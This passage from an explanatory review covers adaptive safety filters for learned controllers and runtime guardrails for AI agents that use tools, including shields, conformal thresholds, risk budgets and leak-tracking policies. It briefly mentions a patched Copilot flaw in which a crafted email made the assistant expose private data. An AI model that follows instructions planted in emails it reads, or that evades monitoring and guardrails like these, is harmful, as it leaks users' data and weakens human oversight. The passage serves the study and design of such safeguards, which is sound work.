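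- every allowed action preserves the condition if the bounds are correct;
- the train has not passed e while the condition holds;
- at least one action, here full braking, is always available;
- a tighter bound never makes a safe state unsafe;
- the rule for calculating bounds from measurements is valid.

Across the four case studies, the framework generated 32 proof tasks. A computer could complete 27 of them with little or no human help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

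The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Suppose the slope sensor's typical error is 0.01 m/s². To keep the chance of a wrong bound to one in 100 million, the shield must add a margin of 0.056 m/s² to a single reading. If it averages four readings from almost the same place, the margin drops to 0.028 m/s².

Each such update uses part of a fixed allowance for the probability of failure. In this case study, the allowance was one in ten million per journey, enough for ten updates like the one above. Once the allowance is gone, the shield stops making statistical updates and relies on its existing bounds.

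A learned policy chooses when to update and which readings to average, and it must do so without access to their values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep only the most favourable one, and the bound would be wrong far more often than calculated. For the same reason, the shield never reuses a reading in a later control step.

Feng and colleagues trained the train's controller in simulation on two kinds of track. A higher score mainly means a faster arrival.

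| Controller | Irregular track, accurate sensor: score | Crashes in training | Smoother track, noisy sensor: score | Crashes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 10.0 | 103 | 9.5 | 94 |
| Fixed shield | 5.8 | 0 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Adaptive shield | 9.1 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 |

The adaptive shield recovered 80% to 90% of the performance lost with the fixed shield. The absence of crashes is less informative because the simulated tracks met the assumptions of the proof. It suggests that the software works as intended, but it is not evidence of safety on a real railway.

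Another case study used a simplified version of aircraft collision avoidance. Unlike the real ACAS X, the adaptive shield tries to infer during the encounter whether the other aircraft is also following collision avoidance advice. If so, it permits a gentler manoeuvre. The adaptive shield scored 6.6 with no collisions, compared with 4.5 for the fixed shield. The unshielded agent scored 6.7 but crashed 987 times in training.

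### Learning behind a shield

A designer can use a shield during training or add it only at deployment. If the agent trains on real hardware, it needs the shield from the start. In a simulator, it can crash safely and learn from its mistakes without a shield, but it may later perform badly when a shield first overrides its commands.

A shield used during training can help an agent learn. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents always did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. But a shield that is too strict can make a task impossible to learn. In one of the simulations by Feng and colleagues, a robot had to find a bridge and cross a river at night. With the adaptive shield, it learned to switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge, and it scored 4.2. It scored −5.0 with the fixed shield, under which it could never establish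 where crossing was safe.

An agent can also come to depend on its shield. Suppose the grid robot is in B3 and proposes "up", and the shield makes it stay instead. If the learning algorithm credits the outcome to "up", the agent learns that "up" is harmless in B3, but without the shield that move would take the robot onto the ice. If the algorithm credits the outcome to "stay", the agent learns little about why "up" was wrong.

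Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, studied a related problem with a simulated cart that balances a pole. The fallback controller always pulled the cart towards the centre of the track, while the task required it to stop either at the centre or 10 or 20 centimetres from it. With a filter that switched abruptly to the fallback, interventions became less frequent at first. But for the two off-centre targets, the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, the agent's estimates of how good its actions were became unstable, and the agent never learned to avoid triggering the filter.

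Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × learner's command + λ × fallback's command

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1)

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its edge, so the fallback gradually takes over as the system approaches the edge. The agent learns the value of p, which sets how late the fallback takes over. Halfway to the edge, the fallback has 38% of the weight if p is 1 and 8% if p is 5. The agent's command still affects the outcome until the system reaches the edge, so the agent can learn from what happens. The blend also reduces the random variation in the agent's commands near the edge, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

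| Simulated task | Abrupt switch: score | Violations | AutoSafe: score | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 50 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

These are averages over five training runs. AutoSafe's advantage is very large for the quadrotor, but for the four-legged robot it is small compared with the variation between runs. On the glucose task, the abrupt switch did slightly better. That task also has little relevance to insulin pumps, because any glucose level between 10 and 1,000 counted as safe.

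AutoSafe's record of zero violations also depended on a fixed threshold. For the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, the table's figures match runs in which the fallback took full control while half the safety margin remained. When the fallback took full control only once no margin remained, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on each task. The researchers had calculated the safe set from a simplified linear model of each machine, which probably explains why violations could occur. With a stricter threshold, at three-quarters of the margin, neither AutoSafe nor the abrupt switch had any violations, and the abrupt switch outscored AutoSafe on the four-legged robot by 1,970 to 1,479.

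Cao and colleagues also tested AdaLam, an older method that blends the two controllers without tying the weight strictly to the safety margin. In one version, the fallback started with nearly all the control, which then shifted to the learner on a schedule, whether or not the learner had become safe. Violations became frequent as the fallback's share fell, and the resulting data were of little use for learning. When AdaLam learned the weight instead, the agent explored too little to improve much on the harder tasks.

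AutoSafe also trained an agent safely on a physical cart and pole in three runs, sending 50 commands per second. The fallback's share of control fell as the agent learned, which suggests the agent was coming to depend on it less. But the fallback remains part of the finished controller, so this does not show the agent would be safe without it.

### What the proof leaves to the model and the sensors

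The proof for the grid robot covers every possible sequence of commands and slides in the model, but not ice that the model leaves out. The train's proof depends on the designer's value for k. Suppose the slope reaches its worst value immediately after the train measures it, much faster than k allows. A train that starts to brake 267 metres from the stopping point will then pass that point at about 11.5 m/s. The proof also assumes that the train's position is exact. If the sensor places the train 50 metres behind its true position, the train could overshoot by 50 metres.

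Even when its assumptions are right, the train's guarantee allows a one in ten million chance of failure per journey, or at most 0.06% over 6,000 training journeys. The guarantee by Corsi and colleagues allows no failures, provided the obstacles stay still, the robot detects them correctly and the disturbances stay within their assumed limits.

These conditions matter for certification. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, analysed how far safety filters, including shields, can help a product meet industrial standards. Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. The main general standard is IEC 61508, and road vehicles have their own, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers must identify the hazards and demonstrate that the remaining risk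 is acceptable. One way to express that risk is

rate of severe harm = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

R is how often the system behaves hazardously, P₁ is the chance that this leads to a critical event, P₂ is the chance that nothing can then bring the event under control, and P₃ is the chance that severe harm follows.

A safety filter mainly reduces P₂. Suppose a machine behaves hazardously once every 1,000 hours, P₁ and P₃ are both 10%, and P₂ is 50%. Severe harm then occurs once every 200,000 hours on average. If a filter cuts P₂ to 1%, the average interval rises to 10 million hours. In theory a filter can reduce P₂ to zero, but only if the designer knows the disturbances and harmful states completely and the sensors measure them accurately, which Hess and colleagues regard as an idealisation.

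Filters also fit several recommendations. ISO/IEC TR 5469 advises developers to monitor AI components and switch to a backup when necessary. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for similar supervision in road vehicles, and IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, especially where the safety requirements are strictest.

Developers must identify the hazards and define the conditions in which the product may operate before they can specify the safe set, because a filter does neither. If they miss a hazard, such as the pallet on B2, the proof will not cover it. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing, since one proof can cover a class of situations, but they say that nobody has yet established by how much. Certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the original controller. Their analysis is conceptual and does not follow a real product through certification.

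The assessor would also have to approve the algorithm that assembles an adaptive shield or, for the train, the rule that updates the bounds, along with the evidence for k and for the sensor's error.

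## Switching thresholds that follow the filter's own errors

The train's shield relied on a designer's figure for how quickly the slope could change. Designers usually have no such figure for a robot that senses its surroundings only through a camera, so they may train a neural network to estimate the safety value function from images. They then choose a fixed threshold, for example 0.1, and the filter switches to the fallback whenever the estimate drops below it. But the estimate may be wrong, especially in situations that were rare in training.

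In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) replaced the static threshold with one that rises when the network has recently overestimated safety. They call the method Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi). They compared it with a fixed threshold using the same network and fallback, so the two filters differed only in when they switched.

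### Adaptive conformal inference

ACoFi builds on a method that Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Like the conformal prediction in *Neural Barriers*, it sets a margin from past errors, but it also adjusts the share of errors that the margin is meant to cover. It works in four steps:

1. After each prediction, measure how wrong it was. This number is the score.
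2. Sort the past scores and set the margin so that a share 1 − α_t of them falls within it. Statisticians call this value a quantile.
3. If the next error is larger than the margin, record a miss (err_t = 1). Otherwise, err_t = 0.
4. Update the working miss rate: α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the designer's target miss rate and λ is the step size. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps α_t equal to α, which works only if future errors resemble past ones.

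Suppose a filter predicts a robot's clearance from a wall, and its 99 past errors are spread evenly from 1 to 99 centimetres. The target miss rate is 20% and λ is 0.05. (The example leaves the history unchanged, since a few new errors would barely affect it.)

| Step | Working miss rate | Margin | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80 cm | 85 cm | Miss |
| 2 | 0.16 | 84 cm | 90 cm | Miss |
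| 3 | 0.12 | 88 cm | 30 cm | Within margin |
| 4 | 0.13 | 87 cm | 50 cm | Within margin |
| 5 | 0.14 | 86 cm | | |

Each miss widens the margin by 4 centimetres, and each error within the margin narrows it by 1. These changes balance when one prediction in five is a miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 20% whatever causes the errors. If a run of misses pushes the working rate below zero, the margin becomes infinite and the next prediction cannot miss. Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on the gap between the miss rate and the target after T steps. With these settings, the gap is at most 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

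A larger step size follows changes faster but makes the margin less steady. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 when they tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the fixed-rate version missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed near its target. Gibbs and Candès examined twelve shares and plotted four on which the fixed-rate version had clearly failed. The adaptive version did well on all twelve.

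### How ACoFi sets its threshold

ACoFi's network estimates Q, which is roughly the safety value the system would have after carrying out a given command. One step later, the filter has a new image and can compute a revised value R for the same command. The score is

max(Q − R, 0)

so only over-optimistic estimates count as errors. From past scores, adaptive conformal inference gives a quantile q. The filter accepts the nominal controller's command if

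Q ≥ q + 0.98ε + 0.02l

where ε is the basic threshold and l is the current distance to the nearest obstacle. (The 0.98 and 0.02 come from a discount factor used in training.)

Suppose ε is 0.1, l is 2 and the command's estimated value is 0.5. A fixed filter with a threshold of 0.1 accepts the command. If q is 0.2, ACoFi's threshold is about 0.34, so it also accepts. If recent errors have raised q to 0.4, the threshold is about 0.54 and the fallback takes over.

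The quantile q is never negative, so ACoFi is at least as strict as the fixed filter except when the car is almost touching an obstacle or already inside it, where ACoFi's threshold can be lower. ACoFi can make the basic threshold stricter but cannot relax it when the network proves accurate.

### Results in two simulations

The first experiment used a Dubins car, a simplified vehicle that can steer but moves at constant speed. Its nominal controller headed for a goal and ignored two obstacles in the way. Huriot and colleagues trained the network with predictable speed and steering, then added random disturbances to one or both. Each run lasted until the car reached the goal five times, or about 600 steps. The table gives averages over 16 runs, with a target miss rate of 20% for ACoFi.

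| Condition | Unsafe steps: no filter | Unsafe steps: fixed | Unsafe steps: ACoFi | Interventions: fixed | Interventions: ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Variable speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Variable steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

Each step under the fallback counts as one intervention. ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed filter in every condition, but it also intervened more. Huriot and colleagues say the benefit is greatest in unfamiliar conditions, but the figures only partly support this. With both disturbances at once, ACoFi had one fewer unsafe step per run than the fixed filter, a 29% reduction and its smallest improvement.

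The second experiment, CarGoal, was harder. A simulated car with two driven wheels had to navigate by camera to a series of goals, past fixed hazards and movable cubes. Each of the 25 runs lasted 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Interventions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 50% target miss rate | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
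| ACoFi, 40% | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, 30% | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| ACoFi, 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With the strictest setting, the car took a seventh as many unsafe steps as with the fixed filter and reached about 30% fewer goals. The 40% setting looks better because, compared with the fixed filter, it had less than a third as many unsafe steps, intervened less often and let the car reach slightly more goals. But with both kinds of filter, the fallback controlled the car more than 40% of the time, and the car reached about a fifth as many goals as it did with no filter.

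### Unsafe by the network's own estimate

In both tables, a step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is too low. ACoFi acts to keep that value high, so a good score shows that the switching works as designed. The score is weaker evidence about collisions, because it comes from the same network whose errors made the adaptive threshold necessary. Huriot and colleagues report that no Dubins car hit an outer wall, but not how often the cars in either experiment hit an obstacle, although the obstacles' positions were available in the simulators.

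In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested ACoFi against actual failures. They trained a safety network on a simulated Dubins car and then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. In the run they describe, ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the patch. The threshold did not rise in time, and the car hit an obstacle, as it did with a fixed threshold.

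The cause is that the score compares Q with R, and both come from the same network. If the network's estimate is 2.0 at one position and 2.1 at the next, the score is zero, even if the true margin has fallen to 0.5. The score therefore measures whether the network's estimates agree with each other, which they can do even when they are all wrong.

Cao and Bansal's own filter instead measures error by predicting a compressed description of the next camera image and comparing it with the description of the image that arrives. Adaptive conformal inference turns these errors into a radius, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value it can find within that radius of its prediction. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time.

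They also replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the replays resembled the training data, every filter rescued a significant number of throws that would otherwise have missed. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the fixed threshold and ACoFi prevented few failures, while the new filter still rescued many throws. With delayed camera images, the best of the older filters rescued half as many throws as the new one.

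Cao and Bansal were promoting a rival method, so their choice of tests may have favoured it. But the zero score on the slippery patch follows from ACoFi's formula and would be a problem in any test where the network is consistently wrong. Their results still support adaptation, provided the error is measured by comparing predictions with later sensor readings.

### Comparison with a well-chosen fixed limit

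Huriot and colleagues tested one fixed threshold in each experiment, 0.1 for the Dubins car and 0.01 for CarGoal. They chose the thresholds that gave the fixed filter the best balance between safety and reaching goals. The learned values for the Dubins car ranged from −7.5 to 27.5, so a threshold of 0.1 leaves almost no allowance for error. ACoFi adds an allowance, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 or 1 would too, and the published results do not show whether such a threshold would have done as well as ACoFi.

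The 40% setting in CarGoal is the best evidence against this objection, because ACoFi did better there without intervening more. But a stricter fixed threshold might also reduce total interventions, if acting earlier keeps the car out of places where it would need the fallback for a long time. A fair test would try a range of fixed thresholds, choose the best on separate runs, and compare filters that intervene to the same extent.

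Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, came much closer to this. They simulated cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. A filter predicted the gap a tenth of a second ahead and changed the command if the predicted gap was too small. An episode counted as safe if the gap never fell below 3 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds. The gap is a physical distance in the simulator, so no learned network judged the outcome.

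| Filter | Safe episodes out of 2,400 | Steps with a changed command | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 0% | 0.88 |
| Fixed margin of 0.09 | 2,133 | 6.51% | 3.13 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 2,137 | 6.57% | 3.07 |
| Zhou and colleagues' adaptive filter | 2,262 | 6.63% | 3.24 |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 2,287 | 6.77% | 3.36 |
| Fixed barrier filter with eight vehicle models | 2,375 | 8.02% | 3.03 |

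The adaptive filter prevented nearly half of the unsafe episodes that remained with a fixed margin of 0.09, but a fixed margin of 0.45, or 45 centimetres of extra gap, did slightly better with almost the same drawbacks. The best filter was also fixed. It required every command to satisfy a barrier condition for eight combinations of vehicle mass, road slope and engine response. It changed commands more often than the adaptive filter but gave a smoother ride. None of the filtered cars collided, whereas the unfiltered ones collided in 904 episodes.

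In another test, Zhou and colleagues used development runs to choose the best of eight fixed margins, then tried it on 180 new episodes. The fixed margin kept 162 episodes safe, compared with 158 for their adaptive filter and 157 for adaptive conformal inference. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. The barrier filter with eight models kept 171 safe.

The adaptive filter was safer in one fair comparison. Zhou and colleagues compared it with a fixed margin of 0.25, which changed commands about as often and by about as much. The adaptive filter kept 622 of 720 episodes safe and the fixed margin kept 595, a difference of 3.75 percentage points that is unlikely to be due to chance. So adaptation can keep more episodes safe with the same amount of interference, though a larger fixed margin may be safer overall.

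Fixed margins did so well partly because of the source of the errors. The filter's prediction assumed that the vehicle ahead would keep a constant speed. When that vehicle braked at 4 m/s², it lost 0.4 m/s in each tenth of a second, and the prediction error jumped from below 0.1 to about 0.4. A fixed margin of 0.45 already allows for that error before the braking starts. An adaptive margin can widen only after the filter has measured the error, when the gap is already closing.

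*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of how to stop a language model from gradually abandoning a character it is playing. Reminders sent when the drift crossed a threshold were at least as frequent as reminders on a fixed schedule, but worked no better overall. Scheduled reminders could arrive before the drift built up. The study recommends that future comparisons give both methods the same number of interventions.

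### What a long-run rate allows

Huriot and colleagues describe ACoFi's guarantee as soft. In the long run, the nominal controller takes the learned safety value below the threshold at a rate no higher than the target miss rate. For the Dubins car, the target was 20%, which allows about 120 unsafe steps in a run of 600. Without a filter, the car had only 15 to 20, so it would also have met the guarantee. The low counts in the table are an experimental result and do not follow from the theorem.

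A long-run rate also doesn't show when the misses happen. Suppose the network makes no over-optimistic estimates for 100 steps. With ACoFi's settings, the working miss rate climbs from 0.20 to 1.20 and q is zero. If the network then becomes too optimistic on every step, q stays at zero through the first 25 of those errors. That makes 25 misses in 125 steps, or exactly 20%, which meets the target even though all the misses came at the end and could have occurred during a single approach to an obstacle. As with wind-up in adaptive flight controllers, the filter has to undo what built up during the long calm before it can respond. Until it does, ACoFi is about as strict as the fixed filter, so it loses its advantage when conditions get worse.

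*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that even a useless margin can have the right long-run miss rate. For example, a filter could use an infinite margin on four steps out of five and a hopelessly small one on the fifth. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) found a milder form of this problem in adaptive conformal inference itself. With a constant step size, the margin moves after every observation even when conditions are steady, so the chance of a miss keeps fluctuating. They prove that any method that holds the long-run rate very close to its target must have some extra fluctuation.

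A designer can instead impose a quota on errors that applies at every moment. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of an inspector who can correct at most one missed fault for every ten parts inspected so far. Unused corrections carry over, but future ones cannot be used early. The first nine predictions must therefore be as cautious as possible, which in a safety filter would mean using the fallback every time. The quota strictly limits the running total of errors but still allows them to cluster. After 100 parts without a miss, the inspector could miss faults in all of the next ten.

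Adaptive conformal inference also treats every miss alike, whether the system stays safe or fails badly. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this "severity-blindness". In their version, a miss that breaks a safety limit counts as 1 + βc, where c is the severity from 0 to 1 and β is a weight the designer chooses. With a target of 20% and a step size of 0.05, an ordinary miss lowers the working rate by 0.04. If β is 10, a miss that breaks the limit with severity 0.5 counts as 6 and lowers the rate by 0.29. In one simulated run, the system broke the limit ten times under the standard rule while recovering from a change, and once under the new rule.

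Wu and colleagues compare the two rules at the same target rate, where the new one is more cautious by design. On the simulated MountainCar task with a 10% target, the standard rule broke the limit on 5.98% of steps and the new one on 1.53%. But with a 1% target, the standard rule broke it on 0.89% of steps, with less severe violations on average and a better task score than the new rule at 10%. On that task, a stricter target for the standard rule gave much of the apparent benefit of weighing severity. The only fixed margin they tested was zero, which failed badly.

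### Spending a risk budget

A risk budget is a total amount of risk that a system may take during a task. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses one to set the limit for each action. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield gives every possible action a cost according to how close it would bring the car to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. (It is a safety filter with a fallback, but formal methods play no part in its design.) The filter accepts an action if its cost is at most

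limit = g × (remaining budget) / (remaining steps)

The factor g is 1 or less and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly.

Suppose the budget B is 1 and the task lasts T = 100 steps. If g is 1 and the car spends nothing, the limit rises as follows:

| Steps completed | Remaining budget | Remaining steps | Limit for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
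| 75 | 1 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

By step 50 the limit has doubled, and the last action may use the entire budget. A close pass is as dangerous at the end of a journey as at the start, so there is no physical reason for the limit to rise. In dense traffic, a g of 0.5 would halve these figures, but the last action could still be 100 times as risky as the first.

Tomashevskiy writes that the limit tightens as the car uses up its budget. With g at 1, this cannot happen while the filter is working. If the first action uses the full 0.01, the remaining budget is 0.99 over 99 steps and the limit is still 0.01. If the action uses less, the limit rises. Only an action that exceeds the limit can lower it, so all the tightening in normal operation comes from the traffic factor.

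The total cost still stays within the budget, because each action can use only part of what remains. Tomashevskiy's theorem proves this under the assumption that the limits themselves add up to no more than B. In the example above they add up to about 5.2, so the theorem does not apply, although its conclusion still holds. A more serious assumption is that the fallback always has an action within the limit, which may not be true for a car just after another driver cuts in front of it.

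Tomashevskiy tested the filter in four simulated driving tasks: merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Each task had four levels of change in the traffic or surroundings. The average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, a reduction of 91.6%. The improvement varied widely between conditions. In merging traffic with the second-highest level of change, the rate fell from 0.1992 to 0.0191, but at the highest level it fell only from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

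The baseline was the same driving policy with no filter, so the 91.6% measures the benefit of having a filter at all. Tomashevskiy argues that fixed limits are brittle when conditions change but did not test one. The obvious one to test is a constant limit of B/T, which is 0.01 in the example. It guarantees the same total, never loosens towards the end, and could use the same traffic factor. A test against that limit would show whether tracking the unused budget prevents any collisions or only permits more risk later.

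## Adaptive limits for AI agents that use software tools

Software agents also have budgets, though these usually limit money, time or computing power rather than risk. In such an agent, a language model decides step by step which software tools to use, such as a database, a web browser or an email account. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual safeguards, which include permissions limited to what the task needs, spending limits, sandboxes that isolate the agent from other systems, and channels through which a person can approve an action or take over.

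Most of these safeguards are static thresholds. For example, a company might let its purchasing agent read the supplier database but not change it, cap each purchase at $200, and require a manager's approval for any new supplier. It might also use a program that scores each action's risk from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.7. These limits have the same problem as the 30-metre braking trigger. The cap stops a legitimate purchase of $210 but allows fifty purchases of $199.

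### Why a safe state is hard to define

The braking example needed only a state (the gap and the speed), a rule for how the state changes, and a distance to the obstacle, but software agents usually lack all three.

Much of the state is hidden from the agent. For example, it can read an email but may not be able to tell who really wrote it. Qi and colleagues cite a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything.

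No equation predicts how a supplier will answer a message, and an agent may also take different steps each time it does the same task. Distance is the hardest of the three. A car 10 metres from a wall is safer than one 5 metres away, but an agent that has read a confidential file stays one email away from leaking it for the rest of the task, even if it never sends one.

Nor is stopping always a safe fallback. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two systems.

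### A guardrail trained in a simulator

In some narrow tasks, designers can define all three. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter called ReGuard for a shopping agent that must get a cart under $50 before checkout. The margin is the budget minus the cart's total, and the agent can remove at most five items.

Suppose the cart holds five items at $20 and four at $12, or $148 in all. The agent can still succeed by removing the five $20 items, which leaves $48. If it first removes a $12 item, the total falls to $136, but the lowest total it can then reach with four removals is $56, so it is certain to fail. The safety value function would drop from 2 to −6, whereas a check on the current total would show only an improvement.

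ReGuard is a small language model that Pandya and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator to estimate this value from the text the agent receives. When the estimate for a proposed action is zero or below, ReGuard replaces the action with one of its own. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without special training, so this test provides little evidence about whether the method is worth using.

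In the second, more demanding test, the agent steered a simulated car past obstacles using only written descriptions of the scene. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a similar guardrail that had exact positions. The figure for GPT-5 was 39.5%, but it is a 2025 model and was set to minimal reasoning, so the gap may not hold for current models.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped the car whenever it predicted one. Stopping prevented crashes in the simulation, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Using a good steering policy as the fallback barely helped, because the classifier predicted crashes only one action ahead, which was too late for the car to recover.

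ReGuard dangerously overestimates its ability to recover. It flagged only 56% of the actions that its fallback could not make safe. Its safety rule also stays fixed after training. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, and few companies could build one that covers everything an office agent might do with a confidential file.

### Rules on sequences of actions

Without a simulator, a designer can still use the agent's history. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose policies of the form

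score = π(A, P, s*, Σ)

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The score, from 0 to 1, is meant to be the probability that the next action breaks the policy. Ordinary permissions are a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

One of their policies covers leaks. It gives every data source a sensitivity level and keeps track of the highest level the agent has read. If the next action sends data outside the organisation, the score is that level divided by the maximum, and otherwise it is zero. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 5 and a file about a planned takeover is at level 4:

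| Action | Permission check | Highest level read | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Email the price list to a customer | Allowed | 0 | 0 |
| Read the takeover file | Allowed | 4 | 0 |
| Email a summary to an outside address | Allowed | 4 | 0.8 |

The agent has permission to read files and send email, so a check on single actions allows all four steps. A filter that searches emails for identity numbers would also pass the summary, which contains none. A rule on single actions could stop the second email only by banning all outside email, which would also keep the customer from getting the price list. The path policy allows the first email and can block the second.

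This is a context-dependent policy, and it needs little memory because the program has to store only the highest level it has read, not the whole path.

The rule is still crude. After the agent has read the takeover file, even an email to book a restaurant scores 0.8. The sensitivity record also covers only one task, so if an agent saved notes from the file and emailed them during a later task, the record would presumably start again from zero, unless another policy caught the saved notes.

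Combining policies creates further problems. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the overall score as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The paper acknowledges this risk. The formula also treats the policies as independent. If all ten respond to the same fact, the true probability of a violation may still be only 10%.

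The proposed risk budget also has a gap. It limits the expected number of violations across all tasks but counts only the score at each task's last step. If the agent sends the takeover summary and then finishes by saving a harmless note, the final score is zero and the leak uses none of the budget.

The proposal includes no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, the company behind the software they use as an example. Nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn the scores into probabilities, so the software treats them as measures of severity, and a cut-off of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm.

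### Checks that continue while a robot acts

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a similar layer of rules on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. The rules check each action before it starts and while the robot carries it out. They vary between four preset environments but do not change through learning. For example, a grasp allowed at full speed in one environment has to be slower near people.

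In 1,000 trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, while a simpler set of static rules that did not check for forbidden zones or missing human approval blocked 59.5%. Two other methods that checked for these also blocked 96.2%, so the gain came from using more context.

The results for violations during an action are harder to interpret. The layer detected 61.3% of them and cut the rate at which unsafe actions continued from 100% to 22.2%. But the simulator randomly determined whether the layer detected each violation, using a preset probability that averaged 60% across the four environments, so the detection rate mostly reflects that setting.

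With the preset probability raised to 100%, the layer detected 96.4% of violations and no unsafe action continued. Detection rises as unsafe continuation falls, although Qin and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. The drawback of higher sensitivity would be false alarms, which they did not measure in this test.

Safety limits can also become outdated when developers update the system. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that received six rounds of new skills. When new versions went straight into use, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. Testing each version first, partly by running it alongside the old one without letting it control the robot, cut this to zero. Task success was 67.4% with this testing and 72.9% without it.

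### An index that follows drift

An agent's behaviour can also change without an announced update, for instance because its inputs change or its supplier alters the underlying model. Kaptein and colleagues concede that fixed policies may miss a gradual shift if each step stays below its limit. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, try to solve this problem with a system called RiskGate. It computes a "Viability Index" between −1 and 1:

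index = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin

Each margin is the unused share of a limit, (limit − current value)/limit. The drift margin is based on how far the agent's recent mix of actions has moved from its usual mix. The fairness margin is based on how much the rate at which the system blocks customers differs between groups, and the stability margin is based on how erratically the system's threshold learner is behaving.

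RiskGate measures drift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two mixes of actions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose a bank's agent normally spends 70% of its actions on balance checks, 20% on transfers and 10% on account changes. If transfers rise to 30% and balance checks fall to 60%, the divergence is 0.042 bits, about half the limit of 0.085 bits that Marín and Chaudhary use in an example. If transfers rise to 40% and balance checks fall to 50%, the divergence is 0.157 bits, which exceeds the limit, so the system blocks the action.

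The limits adapt in two ways. A learning algorithm chooses among seven or eight candidate drift thresholds according to how well each has worked. A separate component, the Autopilot, tightens the limits when the index falls below 0.3 or is heading towards zero. The Autopilot can never loosen the limits, and it stops the agent if it cannot tighten them further.

Marín and Chaudhary take their framework from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed for systems that must stay within limits. Its central object, the viability kernel, is essentially the largest invariant set. The theory also describes which actions keep the system inside and when it would otherwise leave.

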